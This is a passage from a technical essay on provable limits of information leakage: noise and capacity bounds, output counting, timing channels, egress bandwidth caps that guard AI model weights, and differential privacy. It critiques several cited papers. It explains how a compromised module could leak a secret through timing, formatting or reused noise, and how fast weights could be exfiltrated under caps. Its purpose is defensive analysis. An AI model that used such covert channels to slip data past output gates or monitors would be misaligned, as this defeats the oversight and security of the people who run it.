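The module could encode its secret as 256 numbers, each +1/16 or −1/16, so that the input always has a norm of 1. With L = 1, the bound is again 0.178 bits.

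Finding a useful L is harder for a neural network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but the product grows quickly. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024 and a bound of about 60 bits. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but it is difficult to compute exactly for a large network, so clipping the output is usually easier.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, apply a bound of this kind to stolen neural networks. A thief can copy a network by sending it many queries and training a second network on the answers. To make copies easier to recognise, Shen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the original network's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents its inputs. For n independent inputs, they bound the information that any other network's embeddings share with the noisy ones by

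nΔ²/(2σ²) nats,

where Δ is the largest distance between the original embeddings of two "neighbouring" inputs. The argument from a reference distribution supports this if any two possible inputs count as neighbours, since it has to cover all of them.

The bound is the one given by a reference centred on one of the possible embeddings. For the clipped report, Δ is 2, and the formula gives 0.722 bits. Centring the reference on the middle of the ball, with the same variance as the noise, gives 0.181 bits. Recentring can always at least halve the bound, because points at most Δ apart fit into a ball with a radius below 0.71Δ, and the reference can be centred on that ball.

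Shen and colleagues nevertheless call their bound tight. Their theorem shows only that the gap between the information and the bound can shrink to zero as the bound itself does, which would be true even if no information flowed. The bound is still valid, but an owner who relied on it would add more noise than necessary.

### Adding up the hours

Two reports can reveal everything together even if each reveals nothing alone, as the example with the key and the flipped secret showed. A capacity bound rules this out if the noise is fresh every hour. Let X_t be the value that enters the noise in hour t, and let K be whatever the reader knew at the start. The chain rule gives

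I(S;Y₁,…,Yₙ|K) = Σ_t I(S;Y_t|K,Y₁,…,Y_{t−1}).

In each term of the sum, X_t has some distribution once K and the earlier reports are fixed at particular values. The capacity C is the maximum over all input distributions, so it bounds the information the new report carries about X_t. Because the noise is fresh, the new report depends on the secret only through X_t, and by the data-processing inequality it adds at most C bits about the secret. The total over n reports is at most nC bits.

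The module can use the noisy versions of its earlier reports to adjust the next one, and the reader can base requests on them. The proof still holds because it allows X_t to depend on the past in any way. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that such feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, one whose noise is independent between uses.

If the noise has memory, the sum may no longer be an upper bound. Suppose a faulty generator produces the same noise two hours in a row. The module could send zeros in the first hour and an encoding of its secret in the second. Each noisy report alone carries at most 0.178 bits, but a reader who subtracts the first from the second gets the encoding without any noise. A reader who knows the noise generator's starting value can also remove the noise from a single report.

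For the clipped eight-number report, fresh noise gives these limits:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Most bits per report | Most bits per day | Time until the bound reaches 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 16.4 | about 16 days |
| 2 | 0.178 | 4.3 | about 60 days |
| 4 | 0.045 | 1.1 | about 237 days |
| 80 | 0.000113 | 0.0028 | about 259 years |

With a standard deviation of 2, the certificate is therefore worthless after two months. Keeping the total below one bit a year requires a standard deviation of about 80.

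That much noise also hides the report's useful content. If the module sent the same eight numbers every hour for a year, and a legitimate reader averaged all 8,760 reports, the remaining noise in each number would still have a standard deviation of about 0.85, while the whole signal has a norm of at most 1. Capacity limits all the information the channel can carry, so a small capacity restricts useful content as well as secret content.

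### Noise inside neural networks

Most neural networks add no noise when they run, so each input x gives a single output point, whose divergence from any smooth reference distribution is infinite. The mutual information is often infinite too, because a real number can have unlimited digits.

This caused a dispute about how networks learn. Some researchers had plotted the information that a layer carries about the input and seen it fall during training, which suggested that the network was compressing its input. In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true value can't fall this way in deterministic networks with common smooth activation functions. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite set of inputs it equals the entropy of the set for almost any weights. The apparent fall came from sorting the outputs into bins before measuring. When Goldfeld and colleagues added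 Gaussian noise to each neuron, the quantity became finite and meaningful, and they traced its decline to inputs of the same class clustering together. Poole and colleagues likewise warn that an estimator's settings can change the scientific conclusion.

The same fact matters for split language models, which send activations from a user's device to a server. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) prove in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* that a deterministic correction to the activations leaves the information unchanged if the step is reversible, which it is whenever the correction is Lipschitz with a constant below 1. In their experiments, such corrections cut the accuracy of the attacker used in training to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the prompt's tokens (words and word fragments).

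The second step of TADP-RME has this weakness too. It replaces each noisy number x with the pair x cos(αx) and x sin(αx). A reader who knows α and which numbers belong together can recover x with probability 1. The sum of the two squares gives the size of x, and the sign of the first number then gives the sign of x, unless the cosine is exactly zero. Halder and colleagues argue that the step is hard to undo because several values of x fit the same pair, but that happens only when the cosine is zero, so all the certified protection comes from the noise.

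Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead pass each token's activation through a narrow layer of r numbers, without adding noise. Their bound on the information is r log(2B/ε), where each number lies between −B and B and has precision ε. They use at least 256 numbers, so the bound would be at least 256 bits even if each number could take only two values. Identifying one token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits, so the bound doesn't prove that the narrow layer hinders an attacker, though it may.

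A variational bottleneck is a layer with noise built in. For each input, an encoder computes a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each of d numbers, and the layer draws each number from the corresponding Gaussian. With a standard Gaussian as the reference r, the average divergence is

rate = E_x[ ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1) ] nats.

Machine learning researchers usually call the middle quantity in the reference inequality the "rate". It bounds the information that the noisy numbers carry about the input, averaged over the inputs that actually arrive. The designer runs the encoder and so knows p(y|x) exactly. The standard Gaussian is only a guess at the overall distribution of outputs, but the bound holds even if that guess is bad.

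Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, put such a bottleneck between the device's part of a language model and the server's. During training, they penalise the rate, averaged over a batch of prompts, and add other measures that protect the model's responses. They test the defence with attacks that try to reconstruct the text. With Llama3-8B and a set of financial questions, the score of their strongest attack fell from 0.883 to 0.014, where 1 would be perfect reconstruction, while the model's task score fell only from 0.527 to 0.515. With Qwen2.5-7B and a general set of instructions, the attack still scored 0.27.

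Gu and colleagues claim "strong empirical privacy protection", which is fair. The rate is an upper bound, but using it as a penalty doesn't ensure that it is small. If every σ_j is 1 and every mean is 0.1 away from zero, the rate over the 3,072 numbers in a Llama3.2-3B activation is 22 bits per token, and 17 bits are enough to identify a token in that model's vocabulary. A defence with this rate could defeat every known attack, but the bound wouldn't prove that the prompt is safe.

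Training also gives the rate only as an average over a sample of prompts, and the sample could miss a rare prompt with very large means. As with the module's report, the remedy is for the device to fix every σ_j at 1 and clip the list of means to norm 1. The divergence is then at most half a nat, or 0.722 bits, per token for every possible prompt. With fresh noise for each token, 1,000 tokens carry at most 722 bits. The device must also keep adding the noise after training ends.

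### Upper bounds that fail

Many systems have no known channel, and it is tempting to train a network q(y|x) to imitate p(y|x) and put that into the formula. The result is

E[log (q(y|x)/r(y))] = E_x[D(p(y|x)‖r)] − E_x[D(p(y|x)‖q(y|x))].

The first term on the right is the valid upper bound. The second measures how poorly q approximates the channel, and it lowers the result. An error in q can therefore put the result below the true mutual information, so that it is no longer an upper bound. An error in r is safe because it raises the result.

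*CLUB* (2020) proposed an upper bound that doesn't need a reference distribution:

CLUB = E_real[log p(y|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(y|x)].

"Real" and "shuffled" again refer to pairs of inputs and outputs. The bound is valid because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. For the digit flipped with probability 0.4, with evenly distributed inputs, the bound is 0.059 bits, twice the true flow. When the channel is unknown, the paper replaces it with a learned q and calls the result vCLUB. The paper says that vCLUB "no longer guarantees a upper bound".

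If q gives every output the same probability whatever the input, both averages are equal and vCLUB is zero, even for a module that prints its whole secret. Ordinary training could produce such a q. A network trained on the module that looks up its byte in a random table would learn no pattern and end up with a uniform q, so vCLUB would be zero when the true flow is 8 bits.

*CLUB* also gives a condition under which vCLUB remains an upper bound. The learned model of the pairs must be closer, in KL divergence, to the real pairs than to the shuffled ones. The difference between these two divergences is exactly vCLUB minus the mutual information, so checking the condition is equivalent to checking that the bound holds.

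Poole and colleagues describe a safer way to use samples when p(y|x) is known. For each input in a batch, the reference distribution is the average of p(y|x) over the other inputs. This gives an upper bound on average over many batches, though a single batch can fall below the true value. Including the input itself in the average gives a lower bound, so the two together enclose the mutual information. The upper bound can be very loose when the batch is small. They also criticise earlier work that tried to make the parts of a representation independent by minimising a lower bound on their dependence, because that bound can shrink while the dependence remains.

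In the June 2026 version of their paper, Noorbakhsh and colleagues make this kind of mistake. They claim in one lemma that vCLUB is an upper bound for any q, but the uniform q is a counterexample. Their proof drops a term that can't be negative from an equation for the mutual information. That makes the remainder smaller, so it is a lower bound.

A second lemma concerns leakage position by position. If x = (x₁,…,xₙ) is the prompt and A the activations that the server receives, the lemma claims that

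I(A;x) ≤ Σ_j I(A;x_j).

Suppose a prompt consists of two independent random binary digits, x₁ and x₂, and A is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they agree. Given only A, each digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both terms on the right are zero. But A reveals whether the digits agree, which is one bit of information about the pair, so the lemma would require 1 ≤ 0.

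The proof starts correctly from the chain rule but then assumes that knowing the earlier digits can't reduce the uncertainty about the next one once A is known. In the XOR case, knowing them removes that uncertainty entirely. If the parts of a prompt are independent, the sum over positions is a lower bound on the total, not an upper bound. Adding up the limits for the module's hourly reports is still valid, because the owner splits the output into parts with independent noise, and each limit already covers the whole secret and a reader who has the earlier reports.

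Noorbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the quantity they train against doesn't directly bound the leakage about the whole prompt, because their training attacker guesses each token from the activation at that position alone. They then use the false lemma to relate that quantity to the whole-prompt leakage. Their experimental results don't depend on the lemma, and show that the defence made sensitive tokens harder to recover for the attackers they tested. For future work, they suggest an attacker that also uses the preceding tokens. That would follow the chain rule correctly, but a trained attacker's score would still give only a lower bound on the leakage.

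## What does a limit on the size and rate of outputs prove?

A bound based on noise fails if the reader can predict the noise, and the owner may not trust the noise generator. The owner can instead limit how many different reports the module can send. The bound then comes from counting the possible reports, and it holds even if an attacker has rewritten all the module's software.

### Counting the possible outputs

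If a reader can distinguish at most M different reports, then

I(S;Y) ≤ log₂ M.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which learning the secret reduces uncertainty about the report: I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S). With M possible reports, H(Y|S) can't be negative, so the flow is at most H(Y). The divergence of the report's distribution from the uniform distribution is log₂ M − H(Y), which can't be negative either, so H(Y) is at most log₂ M. A one-byte report has M = 256 possible values, which gives the 8-bit limit.

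This proof does not depend on how the module works or how the owner chose the secret. It also covers readers with side information K, because I(S;Y|K) ≤ H(Y|K) ≤ log₂ M. Unlike in the noise bound, K can include the module's complete plans and the starting value of every random generator in it.

Over n reports there are at most Mⁿ different sequences, so the reports carry at most n log₂ M bits in total. This holds even if the module remembers everything it has sent and the reader bases each request on earlier answers. In Twenty Questions, for example, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one object among about a million, but they can't reliably single out one among two million, however clever the questions are.

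No smaller bound can hold for every module with M possible reports, because one such module prints part of its secret every time. To certify a smaller bound, the owner has to add noise or know something about how the module works inside. An informative report has at least two possible values, so counting alone can't certify less than one bit per report, or 8,760 bits a year at one report an hour. To keep the total below 256 bits a year by counting alone, the module could send a single binary digit only about every 35 hours. The noisy eight-number report, by comparison, carried at most 0.178 bits.

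### A narrow passage inside the system

The output itself doesn't have to be short. Imagine that the part of the module that holds the secret sends a status code T, with 16 possible values, to a second part that writes a page of text from it. The secret, the code and the page form a chain S → T → Y, so by the data-processing inequality

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;T) ≤ log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The page may have thousands of characters, but it reveals at most four bits about the secret. The owner does not need to examine the first part, but must check that the second part has no other route to the secret, such as shared memory.

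The number of different values a channel can carry limits how much information it can pass. If a computer stores each of the 256 numbers in a neural network layer in 16 binary digits, the layer can pass at most 4,096 bits at a time. For a continuous signal, such as a voltage on a wire, counting values gives no bound unless a trusted component reads each voltage as 0 or 1 and sends on a clean signal.

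A channel that carries at most R binary digits a second, at fixed moments, conveys at most Rt bits of information in t seconds. This bound is easy to enforce from outside by metering the channel.

### Timing is part of the output

An 8-bit report every hour on a fixed schedule can reveal at most 192 bits a day, so a 256-bit secret could leak completely in 32 hours. If the owner replaced the secret every day, each secret would affect only 24 reports, which would leave the reader with at least 64 bits of uncertainty on average. This works only if the module erases the old secret, since a module that kept a copy could send the rest the next day.

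A reader also sees when a report arrives. Suppose the module must send one report each hour but can choose which second to send it in. The choice among 3,600 seconds can carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits, which is more than the 8 bits the report's content can carry. The reader can distinguish 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 outputs each hour, and 13 reports are enough to reveal the whole secret.

Other freedoms add to the count as well:

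| What the module can vary | Distinguishable outputs per hour | Most bits per hour | Hours until the bound reaches 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 digits, on a fixed schedule | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| The 8 digits, or no report at all | 257 | 8.01 | 32 |
| Any string of 0 to 8 digits | 511 | 9.00 | 29 |
| The 8 digits and the second of sending | 921,600 | 19.82 | 13 |
| The 8 digits and the millisecond of sending | 921,600,000 | 29.78 | 9 |

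If the reader's clock is a thousand times finer, each report can carry almost 10 more bits. The owner doesn't know how fine that clock is, so it is risky to leave the timing free and rely on a count of distinguishable moments. The count of possible outputs grows much faster if the module can also choose how many signals to send. A module that can either send a blank pulse or stay silent in each second has two options in each of 3,600 seconds, so it can transmit 3,600 bits an hour even though the pulses have no content.

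The 192-bit certificate therefore needs fixed timing as an assumption. A simple gate between the module and the reader can ensure this. The gate stores the module's latest byte and releases it on the hour by its own clock. If the module has delivered nothing, the gate must still send one of the 256 permitted values. An error message would be a 257th output, and waiting would let the module control the timing again.

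If the module can write the number seven as "7", "07", "+7" or "7.0", its choice of format alone can carry two bits, so the gate should also read each value and rewrite it in one canonical form. The proof then depends on a device small enough to inspect, but it covers only the line that the gate controls, not covert channels that nobody modelled.

### Caps on data leaving AI servers

AI companies use the counting bound to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights sit on servers that process customers' requests, so the developer can't simply disconnect those servers. But the weights are very large files, and most of what the servers send out is text.

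*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the attack. A companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, traces the idea of upload limits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued for them in 2024. In the post's example, the only wire out of a processor can carry 100 GB a day, so even an attacker with full control of the processor needs at least ten days to send out 1 TB (1,000 GB).

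The cap protects the weights only because the weights are so large. A 256-bit secret could be sent out under the same cap in a tiny fraction of a second. The post makes a similar calculation for small private add-ons to a public model, which are only 10 to 200 MB. If the cap is set to match a team's ordinary traffic of about 0.7 GB a day, an add-on could be sent out in between 20 minutes and eight hours.

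Timing usually matters less on a busy line than for the module. A typical full-sized network packet contains 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits. If a reader could distinguish 1,000 sending times for each packet, timing would add about 10 bits, or less than 0.1%. But a server that streams an answer word by word might send messages of only a few bytes, and their timing could carry as much information as the text. A meter that counts only the text would then give a limit that is far too low.

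Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic from the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as experimental. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It also reported, as a side benefit, that its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

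Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" and claims that the controls make a large theft slower and easier to detect. The report excludes some attackers from the protection it claims, including state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. None of these statements gives a rate, so an outsider can't calculate a U from them. The controls may work well, but they don't amount to a public certificate.

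Anthropic's claim also depends on detection, which the counting bound doesn't cover. If the cap is R and staff stop the theft after time t, the thief gets at most Rt. The hardware can guarantee R, but the evidence for t comes from exercises and past incidents. A commenter on the post pointed out that an attacker who used the whole line for a day would make every customer's request fail, and somebody would notice. An attacker who takes only a small share of the traffic is harder to notice but needs much longer. The cap matters most against a fast theft, which might otherwise be over before anyone could respond.

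### Useful answers set a floor under the cap

If a customer must be able to receive any of N different answers, the line must allow at least N different outputs, so its counting bound is at least log₂ N bits. The bound counts permitted and unpermitted content alike. A server that sends 1 TB of honest answers a day needs a daily cap of at least 1 TB, so the certificate can't rule out the theft of 1 TB a day, even if nobody has stolen anything. In practice the cap must be higher to leave room for busy hours.

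The post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB, so a cap at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. Both figures are rough, and the first contains an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and allows two bytes per token. That makes 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. Correcting the error raises the estimate for OpenAI to about 4 TB a day.

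One commenter used Google's published token counts to estimate that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day, and gave the size of the weights as 1 to 10 TB. On these figures, a cap at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief copying the weights by between 2.4 hours and ten days.

Greenblatt's solution was to compress the text before it reaches the meter, so that the same answers fit under a lower cap. The owner doesn't have to trust the compression software, because the meter counts every binary digit that leaves, even if an attacker takes over the software and sends something else. If the text compresses badly, the bound still holds, but customers have to wait.

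He hoped that a cap on a model's lifetime output could prevent theft through that channel, rather than only delay it, without any need for detection. This would work if everything the model ever writes takes up less space than its weights. He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would come to 10 TB. He later wrote that a trend towards smaller models had made the strategy less compelling, although users don't need to receive the long hidden reasoning that newer models produce.

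Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how far text can be compressed. Their first method, arithmetic coding, uses a language model's predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) binary digits, so predictable words take almost no space. The receiver decodes the message by running the same model, which doesn't have to be the secret one. On real chatbot conversations, the compression program gzip reduced the text to 44% of its size on average, and arithmetic coding with the open model Mistral-7B reduced it to 18%. A version of Mistral adapted to the topic of each conversation reached 9%, or 10% when a program predicted the topic from the user's prompt.

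With 1 TB of text a day and 1 TB of weights, compression to 10% would extend the delay from one day to ten but would not achieve Greenblatt's lifetime cap. Mistral has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so an uncompressed token takes 15 binary digits, and 9% of that is about 1.35. At this rate the imagined books would take up 135 TB, more than the model's weights.

Arithmetic coding also requires the sender and the receiver to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Small numerical differences between their machines can garble the rest of a message. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code at intervals, so that an error spoils only one block.

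The text can be compressed further if the customer doesn't need the original wording. When Anthropic's model Opus rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was 3.9% of the original size. Keeping the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered this to 3.4% without noticeably reducing accuracy. The test covered only mathematics and programming, where an answer can be brief and still correct, so the saving might be smaller for a letter or a story.

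The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model, Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to be sent, because both sides can generate them by running the same copy of Haiku. As with the status code, the channel is narrow. Haiku may write a long solution, but it receives only ten binary digits from Opus. A full Opus solution to a competition problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 binary digits.

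Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, the method corrected Haiku's answer in 23% to 72% of cases on five easier sets and 7% to 38% on three harder ones. Not much of this improvement came from Opus. Using Opus's answers instead of Haiku's own never raised the success rate by more than about nine percentage points on any of the eight sets, and on two sets Haiku did better alone. The set with the 72% result had only 12 problems, and Haiku corrected 67% of them by answering its own questions. Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered, which it couldn't do for a customer's new problem.

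A few more bits would sometimes make a large difference. A small model may be unable to calculate the first five decimal places of √17, but it would get them by asking 17 yes-or-no questions about the digits. Five digits have 100,000 possible combinations, and 17 questions can distinguish 131,072. Ten questions would not be enough. This contradicts Rinberg and colleagues, who give the example and claim that no sequence of yes-or-no questions would help.

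Thieves can compress weights, so the protection a cap gives depends on the size of the smallest usable copy, not the original file. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that checking answers against what the expected model would have written can lower the certified rate. In one test, the rate fell to below 0.5% of the traffic, which would extend a one-day delay to more than 200 days.

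Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the prototype is meant to reveal whether attackers have altered a model, which is a different problem from theft. The company also plans to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Customers' answers would still have to leave those environments, so a cap on outputs could be no lower than the volume of those answers.

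## What does differential privacy prove about information flow?

A statistical office can't protect its respondents by capping the length of its tables, because a useful table contains far more digits than any one person's record. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can influence the output, whatever the output's length. The module's owner can apply the same idea by treating each of the 256 digits of the secret as a record.

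### Three versions of the guarantee

A dataset is a list of n records, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one of them. A mechanism is the random procedure that turns a dataset into an output. It satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set A of outputs,

P(Y ∈ A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ A | x′).

With ε = 0.1, changing one digit of the secret can raise the probability of any report by at most 10.5%, since e^0.1 is 1.105. In randomised response, the oldest mechanism of this kind, the module flips each digit with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.475 here, and prints the result. A printed 1 is then 1.105 times as likely if the true digit is 1 as if it is 0. The printed list still has 256 digits, so counting possible outputs would give no useful bound.

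The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. Pure differential privacy requires that this loss never exceed ε. Gaussian noise doesn't meet this requirement, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Two weaker definitions allow Gaussian noise.

Approximate differential privacy adds a small allowance δ:

P(Y ∈ A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ A | x′) + δ.

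Roughly, δ is the probability that the loss is larger than ε. For example, a mechanism that prints one record in full once in a million runs, and otherwise ignores its data, satisfies the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶.

The other definition comes from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, and limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss. It uses the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α),

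which approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs as α rises. A mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) with parameter ρ if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbours is at most ρα for every α above 1. In particular, the KL divergence is then at most ρ nats. If one record can change a number by at most Δ, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

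Bun and Steinke prove that a pure guarantee of ε implies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so ε = 0.1 gives ρ = 0.005. In the other direction, zCDP implies approximate privacy for every δ, with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ρ = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.53, so converting a pure guarantee to zCDP and back weakens it.

### From likelihood ratios to bits

Suppose that each of the module's reports satisfies pure privacy with ε = 0.1 for every digit of the secret. Any secret can be turned into any other by changing one digit at a time, in at most 256 steps. Each step changes the probability of a given report by a factor of at most e^0.1, so the total factor is at most e^25.6. The overall probability p(y) is an average over secrets, so the ratio p(y|s)/p(y) can't exceed e^25.6 either. Mutual information is the average logarithm of that ratio, which gives

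I(S;Y) ≤ nε = 25.6 nats, or 37 bits.

This proof holds however the secret was chosen. It also holds for a reader with side information, as long as that information is independent of the module's noise.

*The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011) proves the same bound for two parties who compute something from their joint data while hiding their own records from each other. If each party has n records, the limit is 3εn bits, which is 38.4 bits for 128 records each at ε = 0.1. The factor of 3 is 2 log₂ e, or 2.89, rounded up.

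If the digits are independent, the bound can be much smaller. The chain rule splits the total into 256 terms:

I(S;Y) = Σ_i I(X_i;Y | X₁,…,X_{i−1}).

In each term, the reader knows the earlier digits but not the later ones. Since the later digits are independent of X_i, the distribution of reports for X_i = 0 and the one for X_i = 1 are averages over the same later digits with the same weights. Every pair in these averages comes from neighbouring secrets, whose outputs have a KL divergence of at most ρ. Averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights can't increase their divergence, so each term is at most ρ, and

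I(S;Y) ≤ nρ = nε²/2 = 1.28 nats, or 1.85 bits.

If the digits were dependent, a change in X_i would also change the likely values of the later digits, so the two averages would have different weights and this step of the proof would fail.

A mechanism with ε = 0.1 cannot leak as much as 1.85 bits about fair, independent digits. Someone who starts with even odds on a digit can be at most 52.5% sure of it after seeing the report, so the report leaks at most 0.0018 bits per digit. The total is therefore at most 0.462 bits, and randomised response reaches this bound. McGregor and colleagues use the same argument but bound the leak per digit by ε²/(2 ln 2), which is about four times the true maximum when ε is small.

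Bun and Steinke also give a zCDP bound for records with any dependence, I(S;Y) ≤ n²ρ. For the module, this is 328 nats, or 473 bits, which is useless because the secret has only 256 bits. The bound grows with n² because zCDP limits divergences, and the divergence between two Gaussians grows with the square of the distance between their means. Changing 256 records can move the output 256 times as far as changing one, which multiplies the divergence by 65,536. Under pure privacy, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed e^(nε), so the bound grows only in proportion to n. The zCDP bound is smaller than the pure privacy bound only if nε is below 2, which for ε = 0.1 means fewer than 20 records.

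Many secrets fall between these extremes. If a password consists of 32 independent characters, the eight digits that encode each character may depend on each other but not on the other digits. For m independent blocks of ℓ records each, Bun and Steinke prove a limit of mρℓ², which is 10.2 nats, or 14.8 bits, for this password.

### A reader who knows every other record

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, so it describes what someone could learn about that record if they already had all the others. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, make this reader explicit. They propose the condition

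I(X_i;Y | all other records) ≤ ε nats

for every record i and every distribution of the dataset. As with channel capacity, taking the worst distribution makes the condition a property of the mechanism alone.

Pure privacy implies Cuff and Yu's condition, which in turn implies approximate privacy. If either the number of possible outputs or the number of possible values for each record is finite, approximate privacy also implies their condition. The two are then equivalent in the sense that a strict enough version of one guarantees any desired level of the other, but their numerical limits can be very different. For binary records with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Cuff and Yu's general formulas give a limit of about 0.73 bits per record, although each record holds only one bit.

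Converting a bound on mutual information into a differential privacy guarantee loses less. If the conditional mutual information is at most 0.005 nats, then changing a record changes the probability of any event by at most √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1. But no bound above zero on mutual information implies pure differential privacy. A module that openly prints one binary digit once in a thousand reports leaks only 0.001 bits per report on average, but the likelihood ratio is infinite whenever it prints the digit.

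A mechanism that prints a record in full with probability δ and otherwise prints nothing shows why the finiteness condition matters. If the record has N equally likely values, the mechanism leaks δ log₂ N bits. With δ = 10⁻⁶, it leaks 0.000256 bits about a record of 256 random bits, but infinitely many bits about a real number with unlimited random digits.

When records are independent, the other records tell a reader nothing about X_i before the report arrives, and knowing them can only increase what the report reveals about X_i. A limit on what the report reveals to a reader who knows all the other records therefore also applies to readers who know less. This no longer holds when records are dependent. Cuff and Yu take a dataset of n binary records, all copies of one fair coin toss, and publish their average with Laplace noise, the standard noise for pure differential privacy.

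Suppose that the module holds such a dataset instead of its usual secret, and reports how many of its 256 digits are 1. Changing one digit changes the count by 1, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10 gives ε = 0.1. The true count is either 0 or 256, and the noise almost never hides which. A reader with no prior knowledge therefore learns almost the whole bit, and with it every record, so I(X_i;Y) is almost one bit for every i. Cuff and Yu's conditional quantity is still zero for this dataset, because a reader who already has 255 of the digits can infer the last one without the report.

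### Adding up 24 reports

If every report has fresh noise, the parameters of pure privacy and zCDP add across reports. The module's 24 reports in a day together satisfy pure privacy with ε = 2.4 and zCDP with ρ = 0.12. This holds even if the module uses earlier reports to choose the next one, as long as each report meets its own limit whatever the earlier ones contained.

For independent digits, the bound depends on which parameter the owner tracks. Adding the values of ρ gives 256 × 0.12 = 30.7 nats for the day. Adding the values of ε first and converting at the end gives 256 × 2.4²/2 = 737 nats, which is too large to be useful.

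The digits are independent at the start, but they may not be once the reader has seen a report. For example, the reader might learn from a report that the first two digits are probably equal. The owner therefore can't justify the daily figure by applying the independent-digit bound separately to each report. The correct proof treats all 24 reports as one long output with ρ = 0.12 and applies the bound once, to the original secret.

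The sharper limit of 0.0018 bits per digit can be added hour by hour using a different argument. This limit is the capacity of the channel from one digit to the report when the reader knows the other 255 digits, so it holds whatever probabilities the earlier reports have left for that digit. Because the original digits are independent, adding the limits for all 256 digits gives a limit on the total information the reports reveal.

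| Digits of the secret | Bound for one report | Most bits in one report | Most bits in 24 reports | Reports until the bound reaches 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | n²ε²/2 | 473 | 11,346 | 1 |
| Any dependence | nε | 37 | 887 | 7 |
| Independent | nε²/2 | 1.85 | 44.4 | 139 |
| Independent and fair | 0.0018 bits per digit | 0.462 | 11.1 | 556 |

If the secret's digits are dependent, the total bound is worthless after seven hours, even with a parameter of 0.1, which counts as strict in most uses of differential privacy.

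### Facts spread over many records

The example with the equal digits shows why differential privacy suits a survey. The office wants to publish what its respondents have in common and hide what is specific to each one, whereas the owner of a secret usually wants to hide both.

Whether the guarantee protects a fact depends on how many records would have to change to alter it. If the digits are random, the parity of the secret (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s) is as safe as a single digit, even though it depends on all 256. Flipping the first digit turns every odd secret into an even one, so the probabilities of a report under the two parities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1. If the digits are all equal, the majority digit is exposed because 128 digits would have to change to reverse the majority.

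Pure privacy limits the leak from n records to nε nats, but approximate privacy does not guarantee even that limit. For example, a company might store the same 256-bit password in each of 1,000 device records. A mechanism counts how many records contain each value, adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to the nonzero counts, and prints every value whose noisy count is above 292. This satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, because a value found in only one record almost never passes the threshold. The shared password has a count of 1,000, so the mechanism almost always prints it, revealing all 256 bits. A mechanism with pure privacy at the same ε could reveal at most 100 nats, or 145 bits, about the password.

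Bun and Steinke use such counts to separate the definitions. The number of records needed for accurate counts grows with the length of the values under pure privacy and with the square root of the length under zCDP, but it need not grow under approximate privacy.

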